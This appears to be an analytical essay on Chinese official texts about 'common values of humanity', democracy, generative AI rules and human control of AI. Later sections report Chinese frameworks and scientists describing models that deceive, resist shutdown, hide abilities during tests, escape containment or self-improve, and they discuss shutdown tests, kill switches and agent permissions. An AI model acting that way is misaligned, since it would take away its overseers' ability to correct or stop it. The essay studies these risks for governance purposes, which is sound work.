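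In the Chinese text, which appears in DigiChina's *Communiqué on the Current State of the Ideological Sphere* (2013), the office complained that some people described Western values as *renlei gongtong jiazhi* (人类共同价值), "common values of humanity" that transcend time, country and class. But two and a half years later, Xi used nearly the same Chinese phrase at the UN for China's own list of values.

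Some Chinese readers took the UN speech as a concession. Wang Tingyou (2016), in *"共同价值"不是西方所谓"普世价值"* ("'Common values' are not the West's so-called 'universal values'"), reported that the speech had excited supporters of universal values. Some thought the leadership had said "common" only because it was too early to say "universal". Wang, who taught Marxism at Renmin University, wrote in a Party theory magazine to correct them. A month later, Xiang Jiuyu (2016), in *莫把共同价值与"普世价值"混为一谈* ("Don't confuse common values with 'universal values'"), argued against the same view in the *People's Daily*.

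Xiang gave three differences between common and universal values. First, China and the developing countries promote common values, while a few Western capitalist countries promote universal ones. Second, common values respect the diversity of civilizations, while universal values grew out of Western history. Third, China wants cooperation, while the West wants to overthrow governments it dislikes. None of these differences concerns what democracy or freedom requires of a government. Xiang also conceded something close to what a Western believer in universal values would say, that human beings share deep habits of thought and that civilizations with no contact therefore developed similar values.

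Wang argued more convincingly that values change because people form them under particular economic and social conditions, so nobody can claim that a value holds for all classes and periods. Common values, in his view, come from shared needs. Climate change, disease, terrorism and nuclear war threaten everyone, so governments share interests and can reach some agreement. This comes close to the survival framing. But Wang also wrote that humanity can fully realize its common values only after socialism has thoroughly defeated capitalism, a claim no Western government could accept.

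Zheng Dongfang and Duan Tingfang, in *研究"全人类共同价值"的前提性问题* ("Preliminary questions in the study of humanity's common values"), drew a finer distinction, between a value (*jiazhi*) and an outlook on values (*jiazhiguan*). In their view, the six are common values, not a common outlook. Clean water, for example, is good for everyone in a valley, even if the villages disagree about who owns the river. The distinction works well for peace and development but less well for democracy, because people who disagree about what democracy is may also disagree about whether they have it.

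Chinese scholars have also disagreed about universal values. Lin Jian, in *关于普世价值问题的辨与思* ("Reflections on the question of universal values"), described two opposing camps. He argued that Marxism doesn't absolutely deny that universal values exist, but does deny that the freedom and democracy proclaimed by the bourgeoisie are among them.

### Why no state may judge another

Xi (2021), in *Strengthening Cooperation Among Political Parties to Jointly Pursue the People's Wellbeing*, set out most of the official reasoning for an audience of party leaders from more than 160 countries. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

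1. People in every country hold the six values.
2. Civilizations understand the values differently, and each people has its own way of putting them into practice.
3. A country's own people should judge whether it is democratic.
4. Therefore no state may judge another's version of the values or impose its own as the standard.

Xi stated the first three almost in these words. The fourth summarizes the position of the 2023 white paper, in which the State Council Information Office defends every country's right to choose its social system. The office adds that democracy is not like Coca-Cola, which is made with syrup from one country and tastes the same everywhere.

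The second premise is true but limited. Britain has a hereditary head of state and Switzerland holds frequent referendums, and the British and the Swiss don't consider each other undemocratic for it. But different practice doesn't rule out judgement from outside. Neighbours should respect the many ways families bring up children, and they can still tell when a child isn't being fed.

The third premise depends on the people having some way to express their judgement. If a woman in a one-party state thinks her country is undemocratic but can't publish that view or stand for office, foreigners will hear the people's verdict only from the government she wants to criticize. A Chinese official could reply that citizens express their views through consultation and people's congresses, and that surveys find high satisfaction with the central government. The surveys are some evidence of public opinion,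 but people may answer cautiously, and being satisfied with a government is different from being able to remove it.

Chinese officials also judge other countries' versions. The State Council Information Office regularly publishes a report on human rights violations in the United States, and Wang dismissed Western democracy as the democracy of capital and of a minority. Even if such reports only answer American criticism in kind, as a defender might say, the fourth step becomes a rule that China sets aside when others break it first, and the United States could use the same defense.

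Two *People's Daily* commentaries describe what the common values require of governments. Huan (2023), in *Embracing common values of whole mankind*, wrote that peace and development require respect for the UN Charter and for every country's right to develop, and that fairness and justice require rules that all countries write together and a stronger voice for developing countries. On democracy and freedom, Huan wrote that the international community should respect the paths that different peoples choose. He (2025), in *China firmly promotes common values of humanity*, likewise listed "greater democracy in international relations" among China's aims. Both commentaries treat the values mostly as duties between states and say very little about a government's duties to its own citizens.

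### Democracy in Beijing and in Brussels

China officially calls its system "whole-process people's democracy". It covers elections to local congresses, consultation, decision-making, management and oversight, all under Party leadership. Wang described its core as the people being masters of their own country, and socialist freedom as united with discipline.

EU law loosely defines democracy. The Treaty on European Union bases the Union on representative democracy and lists democracy among its founding values, along with the rule of law and human rights. Countries that want to join must show that their institutions protect all three.

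| Question | Beijing | Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a government democratic? | It represents the people's interests and lets them take part in public affairs | Voters choose it in free elections and can vote it out |
| May parties compete for power? | No, the Communist Party leads permanently | Yes |
| Who supervises the courts? | The Party leads legal work | Courts are independent |
| Who may judge whether a country is democratic? | Its own people | Its voters and courts, and other EU members |

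Under Article 7 of the treaty, EU governments can suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently breaches the founding values. The European Parliament called for this procedure against Hungary in September 2018, five months after the country's government had won an election. So even a recently elected government may have to answer to foreigners, which Xi's third premise rules out.

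Suppose that China and the EU both sign a promise to uphold democracy, and a third government bans its main opposition party before an election. The EU would call the ban a breach, while China would probably call it an internal affair. If the EU then cut aid until the government lifted the ban, it would say the promise required this, and China would say the EU had broken the promise by imposing a model on another country. The word "democracy" therefore fails the breach test badly, because the two sides disagree about central cases as well as borderline ones.

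Development is one of the more measurable values on the list, because the UN's goals for 2030 contain 169 targets, though Huan noted that only 15 per cent were on track. Some of these targets, such as school attendance, go far beyond survival. Peace comes closest to thin morality, since it concerns survival directly and the UN Charter already forbids states to attack one another. The list as a whole is mostly a shared vocabulary, but a negotiator looking for a minimum could keep peace and drop the other five values.

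### What human-rights treaties leave open

Wang answered this criticism by pointing to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He argued that the states that supported it kept their own views of human rights, and wrote that they could not have agreed without respect for those differences.

This is a good reply. Walzer also expected each society to work out thin demands in its own way. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments some freedom in how they apply rights, which it calls a "margin of appreciation", even though its member states are far more alike than those of the UN. Most human-rights agreements are open to interpretation, so that alone should not disqualify one.

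However, Wang's argument depends on the Declaration being vaguer than it is. Article 21 says that the will of the people shall be expressed in "periodic and genuine elections", with universal suffrage and a secret or equivalently free vote. Governments can still choose a monarchy or a republic, and choose their voting system, but they cannot reasonably read the article as permission to hold no elections.

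Treaties usually also let someone other than the accused government comment. The UN Convention against Torture defines torture as severe pain or suffering that officials inflict, or allow others to inflict, for purposes such as getting a confession. After 2001, American government lawyers argued that the CIA's interrogation methods did not cause "severe" pain or suffering. The convention's committee of independent experts disagreed, and in 2006 it told the United States to give up waterboarding. The committee couldn't enforce this, but the United States had agreed in advance to report to it.

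China ratified the convention in 1988 and defended its record before the committee in 2015. It has therefore accepted some outside judgement of how it treats its own citizens, though it refused to let the committee open inquiries on its own initiative. The six values have no comparable definitions or committee, although China and its partners could add both.

Vague words can still have effects that governments don't intend. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding accord with Western states that included general language on human rights. Soviet dissidents then formed a group to report where their government failed to comply. The Chinese Communist Party's General Office had a similar worry in Document No. 9, which complained that people were using the anniversary of China's constitution to say the country had a constitution but no constitutional government. This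 may explain why Party writers work so hard to establish a single meaning of democracy at home while insisting that other countries may interpret it for themselves.

### Giving the six values to an AI model

Developers would have to carry out Xi's call to shape AI's values. They shape a model's behaviour by choosing its training text, rewarding some answers over others, and writing rules about what it should refuse. A diplomat can praise democracy without defining it, but a developer must decide how a chatbot should respond when a schoolgirl asks whether her country is a democracy. It could answer yes or no, describe several views, or decline. Declining also requires a judgement about which questions are too sensitive.

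Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, expanded on Xi's call in Xi'an on 21 August 2026. In Sun (2026), *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, he said that AI should not reflect only one region's civilization or one country's culture, and should respect the sovereignty and cultural diversity of all countries. He also said that China helps other countries develop models in their own languages, which often have too little digital text.

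Sun was applying to AI the ideas of the Global Civilization Initiative, which Xi launched in March 2023. The initiative calls for respecting the diversity of civilizations, promoting humanity's common values, attending to the continuity and evolution of civilizations, and increasing exchange between peoples. It treats values as shared but interpreted separately by each civilization, which is the same reasoning as in Xi's 2021 speech.

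The complaint about culture is reasonable. A few companies in a few countries build most of the leading models, and a Cambodian farmer who asks about inheritance may get advice that suits a family in California. A government in Nairobi or Paris could make Sun's point without any interest in Chinese doctrine, so it passes the separability test. It fails the content test because humanity could survive chatbots with a cultural bias.

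Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, doubted that Beijing would apply the principle when its own politics were involved. Taiwan is building a language model from government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this. Chinese officials would answer that Taiwan is not a country, but then the principle protects a culture only if Beijing recognizes the state that represents it.

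### Core socialist values at home

China's domestic rules are much more specific. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI services to uphold the core socialist values. It also forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, content that harms the national image, and material such as terrorist propaganda and pornography.

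The core socialist values are a separate list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. In Chinese, only the words for democracy and freedom appear on both lists.

Zhang Sanyuan (2022), of the Wuhan Institute of Technology, wrote that the common values are the foundation of the community with a shared future, and that Chinese values, meaning the core socialist values, are "the foundation of the foundation". *Common Values of Humanity*, an article in a Beihang University journal, similarly argues in its abstract that China's orientation on the common values can be turned into the common values of humanity. These academics' views don't bind the government, but if officials agree with Zhang, a foreign buyer who asks for a model with humanity's common values might get one that reflects the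 Party's reading of them.

Regulators have also made the domestic values testable. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists violations of core socialist values first among the risks to check. Providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Their model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list of those it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent on a list of those it ought to answer. Outsiders may dislike the lists, but a provider can use them to tell whether its model has failed. China has not proposed any such test for the six common values.

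In Xi'an, Sun cited the Interim Measures as evidence that China keeps AI "safe, secure and controllable". *Anquan* means both safety and security, so under these rules a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb and one that calls for multiparty elections may both be security problems. A foreign government that welcomed China's safety rules as a whole would welcome both prohibitions.

### One model in several countries

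Suppose a company sells the same AI assistant in Shanghai, Berlin and Jakarta, and a user asks whether Marxism offers the best guide to government. In Shanghai, Article 4 applies, and an answer that attacked the socialist system could get the company into trouble. In Berlin, the EU's AI Act prescribes no answer, although it requires developers of the most powerful models to consider the risk of harm to democratic processes. In Jakarta, Indonesia's criminal code bans spreading Marxism-Leninism, except in academic study, so a recommendation of Marxism that would suit a regulator in Shanghai could be illegal in Jakarta.

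The company could make a different version of the assistant for each country. This would fit both the 2023 Initiative, which calls on suppliers to obey local law, and Sun's remarks about sovereignty. But local law would then determine how the assistant talks about democracy, and the six values would add nothing. If the company instead sold one version everywhere, it would have to choose someone's interpretation of the values, which is what Sun objected to.

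China's Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can give German customers different answers. But the effects of training can still reach users abroad, especially when a company publishes a model for anyone to download. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because it found that the original avoided subjects censored in China. American models presumably carry American assumptions abroad in the same way, though no law requires their developers to uphold an official list of values.

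Some parts of the assistant could stay the same in Shanghai, Berlin and Jakarta. It should refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent, and its operators should be able to switch it off. Regulators in all three cities could require both without agreeing on what democracy means.

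## Human control and loss of control in Chinese official texts

On 18 July 2023, before China published the Global AI Governance Initiative, the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Council that people must be able to halt the technology at critical moments. His speech, and the technical guidance that a Chinese standards committee has issued since, come closer to the survival framing than the Initiative does.

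### A button, a wild horse and a rhinoceros

According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zhang set out five principles. Under the second, on safety and controllability, he asked states to build warning and response systems and to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill on their own. He also called for testing AI systems throughout their life. He said that AI's effects might exceed the limits of human understanding, and that people should keep AI from running away like a wild horse.

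Zhang spoke in Chinese, and the English translations differ. In the UN record, humankind must be able to press the "pause button", while China Daily (2023) has "stop button". Governments would find a pause easier to promise, since a paused machine can be restarted. What the button would stop is also unclear. Zhang mentioned it right after testing, which suggests he meant a single system that has gone wrong, which an engineer could stop. But the words could also cover a halt to a whole line of research, which only governments could order. Zhang gave little sign of wanting such a halt, and said that in AI his country would "continue to prioritize development".

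Zhang also made the demand alongside familiar positions. He said that countries should govern AI according to their own national conditions, that certain developed countries were forming exclusive clubs, and that the debate showed how urgent it was to build a community with a shared future. The demand for the button still makes sense without these positions, so it passes the separability test. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his remarks about the horse and the button but leaves out the clubs and the shared future. MIRI is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The memo is useful as a collection of quotations, but its readers would not learn that Zhang made these points together.

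Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. In the passages MIRI quotes, he warned that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people ignore. He wanted UN-centred rules that would make AI an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than a Pandora's box.

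The danger Ding describes comes from rivalry between states, and he did not specify what harm would result. His warning supports the survival framing's claim that states cannot manage alone. A government that is behind in a race has an obvious interest in calling the race reckless, although the warning may still be right.

### Three kinds of control

The Chinese word for "controllable" is *kekong* (可控). In DigiChina's forum on the 2026 Shanghai conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It is useful for a foreign negotiator to distinguish between operators' control of a system, state control of content and society, and independence from foreign technology.

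An AI system that helps doctors in a Chinese hospital read scans can be under control in three senses. The operators control it if the doctors can overrule it and switch it off. The state controls it if it keeps the records regulators require and does not discuss forbidden subjects with patients. It is independent of foreign technology if no American supplier can disable it by withholding chips or updates. Officials often call this third sense *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable". A system can meet any one of these conditions without the others.

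The opposite of the first kind is *shikong* (失控), loss of control, the word Xi used in Shanghai in 2026. It is narrower than *kekong*, and Arcesati thought Xi probably meant AI systems going wrong.

*Anquan* means both safety and security, which further widens the range of possible meanings. In 2014 and 2015 Chinese banking regulators wanted banks to buy equipment that was *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "secure and controllable", but they suspended the rules after foreign suppliers objected that these would favour Chinese products. The phrase was therefore part of trade disputes before anyone applied it to AI models.

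Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, used *anquan* in its political sense in an article for the magazine of China's internet regulator. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* ("State security minister lists six AI risks") summarizes the article. Chen put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten China's political, institutional and ideological *anquan*. His other risks were automated cyberattacks, leaks through foreign AI products, technological monopoly by countries that restrict exports, laws that lag behind the technology, and AI in warfare. He did not list a system that its operators cannot stop. Chen's job is to look for hostile actors, so the omission does not prove that the leadership ignores this danger, but any treaty on AI security would probably need his agreement, among that of other officials.

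### The standards committee's framework

The most detailed Chinese discussion of loss of control is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published each September since 2024. TC260 also wrote the test that sets how many forbidden questions a chatbot must refuse. The framework is guidance and has no legal force of its own.

In version 1.0, TC260 set out principles and a list of risks. According to Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy's summary, the risks inside AI systems included decisions that nobody can explain, bias, tampering and attacks that trick a model. The committee also listed risks that the use of AI poses to computer networks, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics. The ethical risks included the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try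 to take control from humans. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, a database entry, classes the document as mainly addressed to the private sector. A Chinese official body had therefore warned companies that AI might try to take control nearly two years before Xi spoke publicly of losing control of AI.

TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them. It also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's constant attention to information content. In the official *Science and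 Technology Daily*, Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) stressed that the first version had been closely tied to the Global AI Governance Initiative.

Version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports that TC260 drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which also guides censorship. In a passage quoted by MIRI, the committee observed that AI has begun to show "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up their own development by helping to build better ones. It wrote that the possibility of this outrunning human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance". MIRI adds that the committee listed disobedience and deception among the risks of models, and discussed industry reports of models resisting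 shutdown, hiding their abilities during tests or breaking out of the environments meant to contain them.

MIRI wants its readers to believe that China is ready to cooperate, so it helps to check its account against another. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling warning on AI risk"), a Korean analysis written for a different purpose, also describes a discussion of models that cheated in evaluations and refused orders to shut down. TC260 clearly takes these findings seriously, but in this passage it only asks for "attention and vigilance". It could have proposed a limit on how far a company may let AI improve itself without human approval.

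Its advice on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, is more practical. OhmyNews explains that each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A human must approve high-risk operations. Operators who retire an agent should revoke its credentials and shut down any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to the way a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

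These rules do better on the breach test than the Initiative's requirement that AI always remain under human control. For the agent that rewrites its own software for three days, two governments would only have to settle whether rewriting software counts as a high-risk operation. If it does, the company needed human approval before the agent began.

Version 3.0 also lists risks other than threats to human survival. OhmyNews reports that TC260 includes threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and unequal access to AI. It classes supply chains broken by other countries' export controls as an "inherent" risk of AI, alongside technical faults. Its standards for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. OhmyNews concludes that for Americans AI risk means technology escaping from humans, while for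 China it means technology escaping from the order of state and society. But China shares the first concern too, since OhmyNews also says that version 3.0 covers all the disasters that worry Americans. Negotiators could work from the risks that concern both countries, but they would have to persuade Beijing to postpone the rest.

In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 focuses on"), drafters of version 3.0 drew attention to more ordinary problems. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, wanted better routine testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of checks, in which companies test themselves, outside experts verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Inspectors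 could use such a system to look for deception or resistance to shutdown. China has had a pass mark for refusing political questions since 2024, but in 2026 Wang was still asking for regular professional tests of guardrails.

The day after the release, reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about American warnings. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesperson, said China had noted the remarks. He called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and added, "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own." That is almost exactly the third step of the survival framing. Guo neither accepted nor disputed the first step, that AI could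 kill everyone, even though the question was about it.

The table sorts the passages by the kind of control that their context suggests.

| Passage | Whose control, and over what | How clear |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2023: no "risks beyond human control" | Operators, over AI systems | Clear |
| Zhang, 2023: the button | Operators over one system, or governments over the technology | Doubtful |
| Ding, 2025: Pandora's box | Governments, over a race among themselves | Doubtful, because the quoted words do not mention control |
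| Framework 3.0: self-improvement that may outrun human control | People in general, over AI | Clear |
| Framework 3.0: broken supply chains as a safety risk | China, over its access to technology | Clear |
| Framework 3.0: "safe and controllable" as a guiding principle | Possibly all three kinds | Doubtful |
| Chen, 2026: political and ideological *anquan* | The state, over content and society | Clear |
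| Guo, 2026: keep AI from "getting out of control" | Probably operators, over AI systems | Doubtful, though the question was about extinction |
| Guo, 2026: AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" | The state over misuse, and operators over systems | Doubtful |

Chinese officials are clearest when they name a particular danger, such as a machine that kills on its own or a supplier that stops delivering. It is harder to tell what they mean by stock adjectives such as "controllable". Foreign diplomats who want a promise about runaway AI would therefore do better to ask for a text that mentions *shikong* (loss of control) and gives an example of it than for one that promises "controllable" AI.

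### Planning for the worst case

Zhang called safety a bottom line, and Guo used the same expression. In Party language, "bottom-line thinking" (*dixian siwei*, 底线思维) means planning for the worst case while working for the best. Officials apply it to floods, financial crises and war.

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, applied it to AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance", 2025). He used the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station as his example of what to prevent. His article shows that someone trained in Party vocabulary can reach conclusions close to those of Western writers on AI safety, some of whom he cites, though a student's article is not government policy.

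Weng argued that AI systems decide too quickly and too obscurely for people to correct every error, and that assigning blame afterwards cannot undo a catastrophe. He also argued that people have little ability to predict how AI will develop. He concluded that planners should treat unlikely extreme cases as certain to happen. In his worst case, an AI escapes human control, and then values, science and social order collapse together.

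Weng proposed cut-off devices that work independently of the software, like the relay that trips when a circuit overloads. He wanted cities to keep simple offline systems that can maintain water and power if the main AI fails. He also called for monthly audits of models that can write code on their own, and for developers to bear lifelong responsibility for extreme failures. He suggested keeping a group of people entirely apart from AI so that no machine could learn how they think, an idea he took from *The Three-Body Problem*, a Chinese science-fiction series.

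Weng's method has an advantage for officials who do not want to talk about extinction. The survival framing begins with a forecast, and people can argue for years about whether the probability is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. A planner who prepares for the worst case anyway can install the cut-off device without settling that argument.

But the same reasoning supports preparing for any disaster anyone can describe, and a government doesn't have the resources to treat them all as certain. If China's worst case is that America cuts off its supply of chips, bottom-line thinking is a reason to build a domestic industry as fast as possible, whereas it may be a reason to slow down if the worst case is an uncontrollable machine. Chen's list of risks shows that a security official can easily have other worst cases in mind.

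Weng's most ambitious proposal is a global shutdown mechanism. If any region detected an extreme risk in an AI system, certain functions of all similar systems worldwide would freeze until experts had assessed them. The proposal would pass the content test, and it uses no Party doctrine. But a finding in California could freeze functions of systems in Shenzhen, which is hard to reconcile with China's insistence on sovereignty. Weng also did not specify who would confirm the finding. A foreign government could not usually detect an AI accident inside another country's data centre, whereas workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 before Moscow admitted the accident.

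### Scientists who speak of extinction

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who briefed the Security Council earlier in the same meeting, stated the premise missing from Zhang's speech. Giving what he called his personal view, Zeng said that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. In the near term, AI might exploit human weaknesses without even knowing what humans, death and life are. In the long term, he said, people have given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades.

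Zhang thanked Zeng for his insights but did not mention extinction. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, went further, saying that if credible evidence emerged that AI poses an existential risk, states must negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor it. His government had no leading AI company to protect and could accept the survival argument if the risk were proved.

Zeng has since become blunter. In a 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, he said that a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and called for attention to "existential risks".

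Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes other leading Chinese scientists who put the problem differently. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later argued that people should strengthen their defences rather than limit AI's capabilities. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary. He also argued that a truly intelligent machine needs some freedom and cannot completely obey. If he is right, Beijing cannot build the most intelligent AI possible and also keep it always under human control.

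Logogram also considers how far to trust such statements. Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines, but they have some freedom where the leadership has not decided its position. Most of these remarks were made in Chinese to domestic audiences, so they are unlikely to be a show for foreigners. Some speakers have other motives. Zhang Bo, for example, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

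Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists agreed on red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others covered the pursuit of power, deception, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous cyberattacks. Chinese and Western scientists thus agreed in writing on examples of a breach, which governments have rarely done. In London in April 2026, they turned to attacks by people who use AI and warned that groups with limited skills might acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within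 a year.

These scientists have regular contact with officials. Zeng, Yao and Xue Lan are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China abroad much as national AI safety institutes represent other countries. Its Chinese name translates as "research network on AI development and safety", which reverses the order in the English name. In July 2025 it hosted a session on development and safety at the Shanghai conference. ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that Shanghai's executive vice-mayor and the head of a centre under the state planning commission gave opening speeches, and that Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton attended. At the session, several Chinese institutions published safety commitments for companies, which now included guarding against risks from the most advanced AI.

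The scientists therefore have access to officials, and companies hear the same concerns, but this does not show that the leaders accept the scientists' view of extinction. MIRI overstates its evidence when it writes that Zeng, Yao and Xue have all expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, because it quotes Xue only on the fragmented state of international agreements.

Official ideas also enter the scientists' work. Zeng co-led a report for the World Internet Conference with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues present a UN-centred system for AI safety as part of building a community with a shared future. They also criticize export controls as zero-sum thinking that makes countries less willing to cooperate. Scientists who speak of extinction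 elsewhere can also write within the official framework. They may believe both the warnings and the framework, and the framework may help them reach readers in government.

### Which humans?

Chinese and American officials agree most closely on who should control AI when it is used in war. At the 2023 Security Council meeting, Jeffrey DeLaurentis of the United States said that military AI must be subject to a "human chain of command". Zeng asked for adequate, effective and responsible human control of weapons, and warned against overloading the person in charge. In both cases the humans in control are military commanders. Generals in both countries know who their superiors are and do not want weapons outside their superiors' control.

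There is less agreement about AI outside the armed forces. DeLaurentis also said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Takei Shunsuke, Japan's state minister for foreign affairs, said that AI should not be a tool for rulers. Both men wanted to protect people from governments as well as from machines. Zhang did not raise this concern in his speech.

Suppose a provincial police force uses an AI system to read private messages and identify people planning a protest. Officers check its conclusions, correct its mistakes and can switch it off immediately. A Chinese official could truthfully say that the system is under human control. An American would object that it gives a few people control over millions of others. The Chinese official might reply that the head of an American AI company can decide alone how a model will answer hundreds of millions of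 users, and that most of humanity has no control over that either.

Both would have a point, and they could still agree that it would be a disaster if neither the police nor the company could turn off its own system. They could agree on this because the thin meaning of human control leaves open who should be in charge, which is also why it passes the content and separability tests. A democrat may dislike signing a promise that the police system would satisfy, but signing it would not oblige them to approve of the system.

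The thin meaning of human control, that AI obeys people, may not be enough to prevent permanent disempowerment. A small group could use a very powerful, obedient AI to take power from everyone else. Chinese writers have also begun to widen the idea of control. DigiChina's forum mentions an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's 2026 speech, which Arcesati read as extending human control to the preservation of human judgment and power. Americans could endorse that idea, but they and Chinese officials would probably disagree about whether it includes the power to vote a government out.

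Arcesati also doubted that Chinese leaders worry as Western safety researchers do about AI pursuing its own aims. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggested that Chinese leaders had seen the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and that they are becoming more interested as those models catch up. Lu noted that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. If she is right about the cause, Beijing's concern should keep growing as Chinese companies become more capable, and stricter rules for those models would be better evidence of that concern than more speeches.

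Shutdown is a good candidate for a common definition. A Chinese and an American tester could each give an AI agent a task, order it to stop halfway through, and check whether any of its processes are still running, without discussing the police, elections or the shared future. They would have to agree on how to keep the agent from recognizing the test, because a model that hides its abilities from examiners, as TC260 warns some do, might also stop only when it detects that it is being tested.

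## Development, sovereignty and equal access as conditions of shared safety

A rule that AI agents must stop when ordered would not weaken China in its competition with the United States. Limits on chips or on the size of models are more sensitive, because they could leave China permanently behind. Chinese officials argue that nobody can manage a danger to everyone by holding some countries back. They therefore treat development, sovereignty and access to technology as conditions of safety.

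### From a shared fate to equal access

Officials rarely set out this reasoning in steps, but the Global AI Governance Initiative and later Chinese speeches at the UN contain the following argument:

1. AI will affect the fate of every country, including countries that build none of it.
2. States have equal standing. Each therefore has a right to a say in how the world handles AI, and to a fair chance to develop it.
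3. A state that handles the risks by keeping others away from the technology, or from decisions about it, denies them that standing.
4. Therefore states may not manage AI's risks by shutting some countries out.

Few governments would dispute that AI will affect everyone, and Article 2 of the UN Charter already bases the organization on the sovereign equality of its members. But legal equality has never meant equal capability. Luxembourg has the same vote as China in the General Assembly, yet nobody argues that this obliges other members to give it comparable military power. A right to develop AI therefore needs its own defence, for instance that hospitals and schools will soon depend on AI as they depend on electricity.

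Supporters also argue that a country without engineers can hardly monitor dangerous systems. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu, 2026), a report from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, lists safety evaluation tools among the things poorer countries need, along with local computing power, trained people and models for languages with little digital text. This link between development and safety is real but narrow. It is a good reason to help Zambia test AI systems but a poor one to sell China the most advanced chips, because China already has plenty of engineers.

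The argument is weakest where it treats every kind of exclusion alike. Governments with an equal say can agree to limits that leave some of them with less access than others. A government has a real grievance, however, when another restricts its access without giving it a say. American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, are closer to this kind of restriction, since China had no part in deciding them.

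China has also restricted other countries' access to its exports. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export seven rare-earth metals, partly for national security reasons. Carmakers in Germany and Japan had to apply too, although a Chinese official could defend the rule as a response to American tariffs.

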